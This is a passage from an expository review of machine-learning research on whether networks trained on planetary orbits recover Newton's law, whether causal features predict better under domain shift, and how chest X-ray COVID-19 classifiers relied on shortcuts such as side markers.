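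The control method had an advantage, however, because the transformer could not infer a planet's mass from the positions. The force is proportional to that mass, but the mass hardly affects the orbit. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses can be inferred from the movements. The resulting formula, m₁/exp(r), does fall with distance but is still wrong, so missing information about mass cannot fully explain the error.

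In a smaller experiment, three 2025 chatbots (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received an orbit and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor. All three had presumably seen Newton's law many times in their training text, so the difficulty may have been recognising that it applied. Chatbots have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to current ones.

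### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on a planet's state, meaning its mass, position and velocity. Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test of whether a network extrapolates from the state. A few examples always fit many possible functions, and a learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of these functions over others. Their inductive bias probe measures this tendency in five steps:

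1. Choose a description of the world that assigns every input to a state.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small data set of inputs with the labels of their states.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on these examples and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat many times with new random labels.
5. Check how often the predictions for two inputs agree.

Let φ(x) be the state of input x, and m(x) the prediction of a network fine-tuned on one of the random data sets. The probability P is taken over data sets and pairs of inputs. The two scores, for respecting state and distinguishing state, are

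$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big)$$

The MIT article illustrates the idea with a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. Suppose there are three pads and the frog starts on the leftmost. The sequences "right" and "right, stay" both leave it on the middle pad, while "right, right" leaves it on the last. A network that tracks the frog's position will give the first two sequences the same label in every repetition. It will give "right, right" a different label about half the time, since the labels are random.

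A network that uses only the last call will always give "right" and "right, right" the same label, although the frog is on different pads, so it will score badly on D-IB. It will often give "right" and "right, stay" different labels, although the frog is on the same pad, so it will also score badly on R-IB. Both scores are necessary because a network that gives every input the same label would score perfectly on R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

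A planet's state is a set of continuous numbers, so for orbits the researchers replaced the random labels with random linear functions of the state. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 such data sets of 100 examples each. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Lily pads and Othello

The researchers also trained five types of network on sequences of the frog's calls. The networks had a fairly strong bias towards the true position with two or three pads, but this bias weakened as the number of pads grew. With five pads, every network's top choice for the next call was always legal, yet R-IB ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 and D-IB from 0.68 to 0.92. The transformer had the lowest score on both.

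They repeated the experiment with Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board. At least 99% of the networks' top choices were legal moves, but R-IB was only 0.56 to 0.70 and D-IB 0.61 to 0.80. A likely reason is that different boards can allow the same moves. The networks were more likely to treat two boards alike if the legal moves were the same. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had some squares wrong but still gave the right set of legal moves, which is all a network needs from the board to choose a legal move.

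These scores can understate what a network has learned. A transformer trained on 20 million games had about the same R-IB as an untrained copy, 0.70, and a lower D-IB, 0.62 compared with 0.84. But when both copies then learned to predict which player had more discs, the one already trained on games reached 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%. Training on moves had given the transformer useful information about the board that the probe did not pick up.

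### Codes that hide distance

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the planetary failure to the inputs. Each of the 7,000 bins had an initially random code of 768 numbers. Like the random codes for catalysts and additives, these initial codes identified the bins but contained no information about which ones were close together. The network had to learn from the orbits that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001 and far from bin 6,000.

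The transformer learned the bins' coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues used linear regression to recover each bin's coordinate from its code in the published transformer, with an R² of about 0.86. If every bin counts equally, that is a typical error of 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. They argue that a network without reliable coordinates cannot work out the distance r, let alone a force that depends on 1/r².

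This probably explains only part of the failure. The transformer predicted positions with errors far smaller than 11 AU, so it must have had better positional information in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network could store the map in a way that linear regression does not detect. The poor codes may have made the force law harder, but not impossible, to learn.

To see what makes a good map emerge, they trained small transformers on points from simple waves. With V bins and D training points, the share of the variance in position that the codes missed was roughly

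$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Making the codes longer than eight numbers hardly helped. Using fewer, wider bins helped, but very wide bins limit how precisely a network can predict.

### Continuous coordinates and noisy training

A simpler remedy is to enter the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions have similar values. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that a network forecasting many steps ahead has to use its own predictions as inputs, so small errors accumulate until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Bins limit these errors by restricting each prediction to a fixed set of positions.

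Their solution was to add random noise to the earlier positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target. If f is the network, σ the amount of noise and ε a random vector, training minimises

$$L = \sum_i \left\| r_{i+1} - f(r_i + \sigma\varepsilon_i, \ldots, r_0 + \sigma\varepsilon_0) \right\|^2$$

Training with noise teaches the network to predict well from slightly wrong positions. The orbits had semi-major axes between 0.5 and 2, and a noise level of 0.1 worked best. With well-chosen noise, continuous coordinates gave smaller errors than bins for every amount of training data. Without noise, they could do worse than bins with a lot of data, which fits what Vafa and colleagues found.

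### Ellipses from long contexts, forces from short ones

These two changes improved the predictions, but the network still did not represent forces precisely. The third change was to the context length, the number of earlier positions that the network can use. Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration, so over a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

$$r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,r(t) - r(t-\Delta t) - \frac{GM\,r(t)}{\|r(t)\|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

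where r is now the planet's position relative to the star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A network that receives only two positions has to work out that pull to predict well. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

Liu and colleagues checked this with linear probes, which are linear regressions that try to recover a quantity from the numbers inside a network. The table gives the best R² they found:

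| Context length | Force | Size, shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 positions | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these extremes, the networks gradually shifted from forces to ellipses as the context grew. Each network also contained a rough version of the other description, so the difference is one of degree. The scores of 0.9 are hard to interpret without knowing how well the raw positions alone would do. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) recommends making this comparison for every probe.

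The long-context networks also made better predictions. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them, whereas a step-by-step calculation passes each error on to the next step. A researcher who chose the context length by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked a network that fits ellipses. As in Shmueli's example of the two regressions, the model closer to the mechanism predicted less accurately.

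### How much the researchers needed to know

Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they looked for force inside the network because they knew that force mattered. Someone studying an unknown law would have neither clue. *From Kepler to Newton* defends the changes as generic because their assumptions "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". The assumptions are that nearby places should look similar to the network, small errors should not ruin its predictions, and recent events should matter more than older ones, all of which hold for much of physics.

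The defence works for continuous coordinates and noisy training, which both improved the predictions, so a researcher could have discovered them without knowing the law. It is weaker for the short context of two positions, which made the predictions worse. The data would have given researchers no reason to prefer it to a context of 100.

The short context also depended on giving every orbit the same value of GM, whereas the stars in the original experiment had different masses. A planet's location and speed can be worked out from two positions, but the strength of its star's pull cannot, so with stars of unknown mass a network would need at least three. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and did not fine-tune their network on forces, so their results do not show that it would have passed the original test.

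Building more knowledge into a network can help it recover the true law. Vafa and colleagues cite a network by Lemos and colleagues (2023) that had Newton's laws of motion built in and recovered his law of gravity from orbits.

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the second study, Liu does not regard fitting ellipses as a failure. People can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and if a network has only one task, several descriptions of the world may work equally well. Liu suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, whose paths follow no simple curve that a network could extend. This seems a better answer to the objection than a short context, because a network that used forces would then predict more accurately. But the orbit experiments did not test this suggestion.

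### Further tests in 2026

Later work also found regularities like Kepler's inside a network. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network trained on simulated positions and velocities without physical labels. An analysis of its internal variables recovered Kepler's rule that the frequency f of an orbit is proportional to a^(−3/2), where a is half the ellipse's length. The fitted exponent was −1.4991. A physicist can get from this rule to gravity in one step, at least for circular orbits, where the inward acceleration is

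$$4\pi^2 f^2 a \propto a^{-3} \cdot a = a^{-2}$$

But that step uses Newton's laws of motion, and the fitted exponent does not show that the network takes it.

In simpler systems, the easiest way to predict may be the method physicists use. A research highlight from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, reports that transformers trained on an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, compute the matrix exponential. Physicists use the same calculation to get the oscillator's next state from its current one.

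Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, returned to planets and kept the 7,000 bins, but used only 100,000 single-planet systems. They tried several ways of adding physical information, including training the transformer to also output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This reduced the average squared error in position over five training runs from 0.86 to 0.14 AU², and the error fell in every run. The evidence that the constancy mattered is weaker, because training on angular momentum beat training on a comparable quantity that changes along the orbit in only three of the five runs.

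Versions that forecast better did not predict forces much better. The researchers fine-tuned each version on 25 force labels per orbit and measured how well the predicted directions matched the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no agreement on average. The plain transformer scored 0.34, the version trained on angular momentum scored 0.36, and a version that had learned to output forces during its original training scored 0.28. The best of the nine versions scored 0.54, using positions relative to the star and an extra training objective that linked changes inside the network to the planet's movement. Each version was trained only once, so the ranking is uncertain, but no version came close to Newton's law.

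The most accurate forecaster in the main comparison calculated how the bodies move relative to one another. Its squared error was 0.06 AU², compared with 0.20 AU² for a similar version without that calculation. But linear probes for acceleration left about 99% of the squared error unexplained in both versions. The more accurate version had been trained only on systems with one planet. When Christou and colleagues tested it on systems with four, its squared error rose to about 50,000 AU², compared with 97 AU² for guessing that the planets would not move.

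## Whether causal features predict better in new domains

Newton's law works for four planets as well as for one, because adding planets does not change how any two bodies attract each other. Many researchers argue from examples like this that a predictor should use only the causes of the outcome, because a cause should act in the same way in every domain. Theorems support this advice under certain conditions, but in a large test on real data, predictors that used every available feature did better.

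### Why direct causes should be stable

Suppose the outcome Y depends on a set S of direct causes and on noise ε that is independent of them:

$$Y = g(X_S, \varepsilon)$$

In a new domain, the causes may take different values, and the other features may relate to one another differently. But P(Y | X_S), the distribution of the outcome given its direct causes, stays the same as long as g and the noise distribution do. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove this for linear models, provided no intervention acts on the outcome itself. If a direct cause is missing from the set, or a more remote cause is used in its place, the relation between the features and the outcome may change between domains.

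In the earlier weather example, the ground was wet on 10% of dry days, and rain followed wet ground 55% of the time. If a second town had the same weather, but people there washed the streets so often that the ground was wet on half of all dry days, rain would follow wet ground only about 33% of the time. The chance of rain after a rainy day would still be 70%, so a forecast based on today's weather would work equally well in both towns.

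Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, turned this stability into a guarantee. Let 𝒫 be the collection of all domains in which the relation between Y and X_S stays the same, however much everything else changes. Among all predictors f, including those that use every feature, none has a lower worst-case error over these domains than the one based on X_S alone:

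$$E[Y \mid X_S] \in \arg\min_f \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big]$$

In the linear case, the predictor based on X_S has the same expected squared error in all these domains, equal to the variance of the noise. A predictor that uses more features may do better in some domains, but the collection includes one in which the extra features are pure noise. In that domain the larger predictor cannot do better than the one based on X_S, so its worst-case error cannot be lower.

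The guarantee concerns only the worst domain, so the rival could still be more accurate in every domain anyone encounters. The guarantee also assumes the relation will hold in the new domain, which nobody can test with data from the old ones. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nothing useful can be proved about new domains without an assumption of this type.

They also describe a case in which the causal predictor is more accurate on average in new domains. One feature, Z, is an effect of the outcome Y, with Z = γY + noise, and the coefficient γ varies randomly between domains. If γ averages zero, a predictor fitted to the pooled data with Z included has a larger average error in new domains than one that uses only the causes. If γ usually has the same sign, the causal predictor has the smaller average error only when γ varies enough.

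### Searching for invariant features

Researchers rarely know all the direct causes in advance. Peters and colleagues proposed finding them by testing for invariance, a method they call invariant causal prediction:

1. Collect data from several domains. The researcher does not need to know what makes them differ.
2. For every subset of the features, fit a regression that predicts the outcome.
3. Test whether the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors fit every domain, and reject the subset if they do not.
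4. Report only the features that appear in every subset that survives.

If the assumptions hold, the set of direct causes will pass the test with high probability, and in that case every reported feature is a direct cause. The researcher can choose the acceptable risk of a false discovery, such as 5%. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features require about a million tests.

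One example uses measurements of gene activity with and without interventions on other genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the data with interventions, so the researchers could reject the empty set of features. Once they accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of data. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause, but a test with little data can miss a real difference.

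The method often returns no features, because it can identify a cause only if the domains differ in the right way. In the weather example, it rains on 25% of days in both towns, so the empty set passes the test. No feature can therefore be in every subset that passes, even though wet ground on its own fails. Suppose we added a third set of records that deliberately oversampled rainy days, so that it rained on 60% of the recorded days. Rain would then follow 46% of those days, the empty set would fail, and the method would correctly return today's weather.

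### Learned features and coloured digits

Selecting features one at a time makes little sense for images, where no single pixel causes the label. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimisation, which extends the idea to features that a network learns. The network turns the input X into features φ(X), and a final classifier f uses them to make a prediction. Training minimises the total error over the training domains while requiring the same f to be the best possible classifier for φ(X) in each one.

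The standard test uses handwritten digits with artificial colours. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), the colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. A classifier that relies on colour should be more confident in the first domain than in the second, so no single classifier of this kind is ideal for both. The digit's shape is equally informative in both domains, so a single classifier based on shape can be ideal for both.

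*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a simpler version with one shape feature and one colour feature. When colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training, an ordinary model relied mostly on colour and was nearly 99% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 14% when the researchers reversed the link between colour and label. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% throughout.

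In that simulation, the researchers told the causal predictor which feature to use. Invariant risk minimisation has to work this out from the data and is much less reliable. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* reports that if the colours in a new domain followed a different rule, the worst-case risk would be about 0.95 for ordinary training and 0.65 for invariant risk minimisation. These figures are probably error rates, in which case even invariant risk minimisation could do worse than guessing between the two labels.

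On medical data with artificial correlations, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that methods designed for new domains significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the misleading correlation was extreme. Even then, those methods did much worse than a model trained on data without that correlation.

### Sixteen tasks with real changes of domain

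Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested causal features on 16 tables of data about people, where the changes of domain were real. The outcomes included income, unemployment, voting, diabetes and death in hospital. With help from published research and a medical practitioner, they sorted the features into overlapping groups:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them.
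- Arguably causal features include all of the above, plus those that may affect the outcome and those that both affect it and respond to it.
- Anti-causal features almost certainly respond to the outcome, and it is hard to argue that they affect it.

In the diabetes task, the domains were racial groups, and the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

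The researchers trained about 42,000 models, using many methods for each set of features, and selected the best by accuracy on held-out cases from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate in both the training domains and new ones, although some differences were within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with only the causal features in every task. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome.

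In seven tasks, causal predictors lost significantly more accuracy in a new domain than predictors with all the features, although one might expect them to lose less, even if they start from a lower level. The only task in which they lost less was hospital mortality, because there they predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

The size of the effect varied greatly between tasks. For diabetes, the differences in new domains were about one percentage point, while for income they were much larger. Slides for *When Shifts Happen*, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, give the accuracy of several methods with Nastl and Hardt's feature sets, apparently averaged over tasks:

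| Method | Domain | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | Familiar | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Boosted decision trees | New | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | Familiar | 80.5% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| Neural network | New | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Familiar | 67.9% | 68.2% | 71.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | New | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

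With boosted trees, using all the features instead of only the causal ones raised accuracy in new domains by 7.1 points. The arguably causal features accounted for 6.8 of those points, and the remaining features for only 0.3. With the neural network, adding the remaining features reduced accuracy by half a point. The evidence is therefore strong that using only the few features that are certainly causal makes predictions worse, but much weaker that adding clearly non-causal features improves them.

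In the two intensive-care tasks, Nastl and Hardt classed only five of the 7,491 features as causal and 1,445 as arguably causal. A comparison of a model that uses those five features with one that uses thousands therefore reflects the number of features as well as their causal status.

Methods designed to find causes automatically did not help either. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods did not outperform ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where the comparison was possible. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of six tasks. An older algorithm, PC, did so in four of 14, but it identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

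Nastl and Hardt also tried removing single features and drawing 500 random subsets for each task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Those subsets all lacked the feature recording which skill the question tested. That skill almost certainly affects the answer, so the exception does not support the claim that causal features predict better in new domains.

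### When a proxy replaces a missing cause

Anti-causal features were available in five tasks. On their own they predicted no better than a constant guess in familiar domains, but adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give an example that helps to explain how a feature can be useless alone and useful in combination:

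$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y$$

$$X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$$

C₁, C₂ and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome Y has two direct causes, C₁ and C₂, but the analyst can observe only C₂. X does not affect Y, but it is a proxy for C₁. In a hospital, for example, C₁ could be a bodily state that nobody can measure directly, and X could be a laboratory result that partly reflects it.

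The best prediction of Y from C₂ alone is C₂. Its error is C₁ + ε_Y, so the expected squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.

Adding X to C₂ gives C₁ + ε_X, which is a noisy measurement of the missing cause. Half of its variance comes from C₁ and half from noise, so the best estimate of C₁ is half the measurement. The best prediction is therefore

$$E[Y \mid C_2, X] = C_2 + \frac{X + C_2}{2} = \frac{3C_2 + X}{2}$$

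The remaining uncertainty about C₁ has a variance of 0.5, so the expected squared error falls to 1.5. Yet X is uncorrelated with Y, because C₁ moves them in the same direction, C₂ moves them in opposite directions, and the two effects cancel. An analyst who screened features one at a time would discard X.

Now suppose the analyst uses both formulas, without refitting, in a new domain where X contains extra noise of variance d². The second formula gives X a weight of 1/2, so its error rises to

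$$1.5 + \frac{d^2}{4}$$

Including the proxy therefore makes predictions worse once d² exceeds 2. At that threshold, the variance of X has risen from 3 to 5. If the analyst could refit the formula in the new domain, X would receive a smaller weight and still help slightly.

Other changes affect the two formulas differently:

| Change in the new domain | Error with C₂ | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
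| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to C₂ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to X | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average of C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |

The last row shows why the observed direct cause is not always a safe choice. When the average of C₁ rises, Y rises for any given value of C₂, even though the mechanism is unchanged. X also rises, so the formula with the proxy corrects for half of the change.

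In general, let U be the unobserved causes and C_s the observed ones. In domain e, the relation that an analyst can observe is

$$P_e(Y \mid C_s) = \int P(Y \mid C_s, U)\, P_e(U \mid C_s)\, dU$$

The first factor under the integral is the mechanism, which stays the same across domains, and the second is the distribution of the unobserved causes, which can vary. The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues still holds, but its assumption fails if C₁ shifts, because C₂ is then no longer an invariant set. No other subset of C₂ and X is invariant either, so a method that requires invariance would have no features to use. If it fell back on predicting the average of Y, it would do worse than a model that uses only C₂.

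Zuo and Wang propose choosing features separately for each new domain. Their algorithm fits one predictor to each candidate set of features. It then learns from the training domains how summaries of the features, such as their variances and correlations, relate to each predictor's accuracy. In a new domain, it selects a predictor using only the features, not the outcomes. In the example, an unusually large variance of X could be a signal to drop X.

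Such a signal can be ambiguous. Adding noise of variance 4 to X raises the variance of X to 7, but so does increasing the variance of C₁ by 4. No analysis of C₂ and X alone can distinguish the two changes. The analyst should drop X in the first case, where the error is 2 without it and 2.5 with it, but keep X in the second, where the error is 6 without it and 2.5 with it. The algorithm outperformed fixed sets of features in simulations and in two applications, but its gains on census income data were small.

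*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) also attributes Nastl and Hardt's result to unobserved variables, especially confounders. In one of its simulations, the outcome rises with a feature within every domain but falls with it in a regression on the pooled data, because the confounder differs between domains. Invariant risk minimisation made a similar mistake. Adding a proxy for the confounder improved the predictions.

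### When the mechanism itself changes

Besides missing causes, another possible explanation is that a mechanism can differ between domains. American states have different rules about who may receive food stamps, so even a complete list of a household's circumstances would not predict food stamp receipt the same way in every state. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists expect such differences. Smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee, for example, but much less in California.

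If two domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best prediction for each kind is the same in both. An analyst with enough data to learn that prediction has no reason to leave out any feature that improves it. Nastl and Hardt suggest that many ordinary tabular datasets may be close to this case.

### Whether the chosen features were really causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of Nastl and Hardt's causal features were not stable. They examined three of the tasks with the largest performance gaps between causal features and all features. Many of the features whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains were features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal. In the income task, these included place of birth and race, while many non-causal features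 had a nearly constant relation to the outcome. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or there were unmeasured confounders.

This is a good explanation of why the causal predictors failed, but it does not make causal features easier to use. Nastl and Hardt consulted the research literature and still ended up with unstable features, so other analysts would probably have the same problem. They say that their results do not contradict the theory, but that its assumptions seem unrealistic for such data. The evidence of instability appears to consider one feature at a time, which is a weakness because the theory concerns the complete set of causes. Their joint relation to the outcome can be stable even if the relation between each single cause and the outcome is not.

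Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which causal features do better:

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top \mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

Here x is the causal feature, **r** is a list of features labelled non-causal, and s is 1 in the training data. The predictor that used all the features was more accurate when s was also 1 in the test data, but the predictor that used only x was more accurate when s was −1 there.

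If x and **r** are independent, then apart from the noise, the predictor with all features has an error of (s − 1)²B and the causal predictor has an error of s²B, where B is the variance of **b**ᵀ**r**. The causal predictor therefore has the lower error only if s falls below 1/2, which means **r** must lose more than half of its effect. The simulation is also a slightly odd illustration of non-causal features, because its equation generates y from **r**.

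### Benchmarks that leave the proxies intact

In both worked examples, leaving out a non-causal feature improves predictions in the new domain only if the feature's link to the outcome weakens greatly or reverses. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derived a similar condition for benchmarks, the standard data sets researchers use to compare methods. A benchmark can show the benefit of causal features if the non-causal correlations reverse in the new domain or become sufficiently noisy.

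Many benchmarks do not meet this condition. A model might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, as Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains. If the new domain also shows cows on grass, the background will help there too. *Spawrious* (2023) describes a satellite-image benchmark in which buildings and land uses differ in frequency between African and other regions. The test images come from later years, but they do not reverse the regional pattern.

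Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, identify such benchmarks by plotting models' accuracy in the training domains against their accuracy in the new one. A rising line means that the models that are more accurate in training are also more accurate in the new domain. A benchmark that broke the non-causal correlations would not produce this line, because models that relied on them would do better in training and worse in the new domain. Most of the leading benchmarks that the researchers examined did produce it. They recommend looking for data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic. The 2009 pandemic was such a test for Google Flu Trends.

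An overall positive correlation between accuracy in training and accuracy in a new domain can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched benchmarks for groups of test cases on which models with higher accuracy in training had lower accuracy in the new domain, and found some that contained more than half of the test set. A search like this can find patterns that arose by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the groups consisted of recognisably similar cases.

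These criticisms show that a benchmark without broken correlations cannot test whether a model would still predict well when correlations break, but they do not show how often that happens in practice. The changes in Nastl and Hardt's data were real differences between groups of people, and someone who expects similar differences has good reason to use every feature. Causal features may be safer under other changes. Nastl and Hardt suggest the examples of predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, where asthmatics would not receive the extra care that protected them in hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the record-keeping system.

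### Causal structure as a guide

Two studies from 2026 report benefits from causal reasoning without requiring a list of known causes. Behnam and Wang (2026) note in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* that different causal structures call for different kinds of invariance. If a disease causes the symptoms used as a model's inputs, those symptoms should have the same distribution in every domain among people with the disease. If the inputs cause the outcome, the outcome should have the same distribution in every domain for given inputs. A method that enforces the wrong kind of invariance discards useful information.

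Their method measures how badly the learned features violate each kind of invariance and gives more weight to the kinds it can satisfy while still predicting well. It outperformed methods that use a fixed kind of invariance on the coloured digits, and it had the best accuracy on three image benchmarks. The digits are the better evidence, because Salaudeen and colleagues found that many data sets in the collection that includes these benchmarks leave the non-causal correlations intact.

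*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses causes to guide the construction of new features. It first estimates a causal diagram from the data and sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. It then combines features by arithmetic, much as SISSO does, and keeps combinations that improve the predictions. The search favours direct causes (weight 1.0) over indirect causes (0.6) and other features (0.2), but does not exclude any features.

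The researchers tested CAFE on American census data, some of it from the same survey that Nastl and Hardt used. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, before and after each change of domain:

| Outcome and change of domain | Original features | Constructed without causal guidance | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
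| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

CAFE lost 5% to 9% of its score, compared with 13% to 18% for the original features. Features constructed without causal guidance did worst in all three new domains, so searching only for correlations can make a predictor more fragile. However, the two search methods differ in more than their use of causes. When Malarkkan and colleagues replaced only the causal grouping in CAFE with one based on correlations, the score fell by 8% on a wine data set and 3% on a housing data set, but those tests involved no change of domain.

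These results are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's, since CAFE can still use non-causal features but uses them less. CAFE's advantage also has the limits that the theory predicts. When the researchers removed one true cause from a simulated manufacturing data set, CAFE's advantage over the search without causal guidance was 4.3%, and when they removed three it was 1.2%. In another test, CAFE kept its advantage when they made small or moderate changes to the coefficients that link the causes to the outcome, but lost it when the changes were large.

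## Coincidences found in medical imaging and drug discovery

Nastl and Hardt could sort features such as education and blood pressure by what they stand for. Researchers can't sort the pixels of an X-ray or the positions of atoms in a drug molecule this way, so they find out what a model relies on by changing its inputs. In a partial-input test, they remove information the model should need and check whether its accuracy falls. They can also alter one detail of an input and check whether the prediction changes.

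Such tests have found several models that were highly accurate for the wrong reasons. The published cases show how to detect this problem, but they can't show how common it is, because researchers tend to test models and data they already suspect and are less likely to write a paper about a model that passes.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks the same way to see what they relied on. As in the earlier studies, the positive and negative images in their first training set came from different sources, with the 112,120 negative images from one American hospital and the 408 positive ones mostly from figures in scientific papers. A network could therefore infer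 the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the sources, such as the cropping or the lettering. The second training set was better matched because all of its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, though the 96,270 negative ones were from a single hospital and the 1,596 positive ones from several.

Both sets of networks had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from their own data set, but DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other data set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance, or slightly more.

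Scientific papers tend to print images with obvious signs of disease, so the networks might have learned genuine signs that many Spanish patients lacked. To check this, the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Simpler models had the same gap, so the networks' complexity did not explain it either.

X-rays often carry a small marker that identifies the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. The team swapped the markers between one image from a COVID-negative patient and one from a COVID-positive patient. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive patient it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so other parts of that image mattered too. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.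 None lowered the positive patient's probability by more than the marker swap had, and only four raised the negative patient's probability by more.

In another image, they moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive images. The predicted probability rose from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. Because these changes are interventions on the input, they show that the markers and shoulder position affected the predictions. They don't measure how much of the networks' overall accuracy came from each cue.

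Testing a predictor at a new hospital may not reveal that it relies on a misleading cue if the cue is also present there. In the Spanish data, the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back in 58% of the positive images and 5% of the negative ones. A predictor that used only this difference would have an AUC of 0.77 on those images, about as good as the networks' scores on unfamiliar data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could learn to detect the direction of the X-rays and the patient's sex, and that both abilities carried over to new hospitals. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This conclusion is plausible but less certain than the results of the marker swaps, because they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from cues that the data sets shared.

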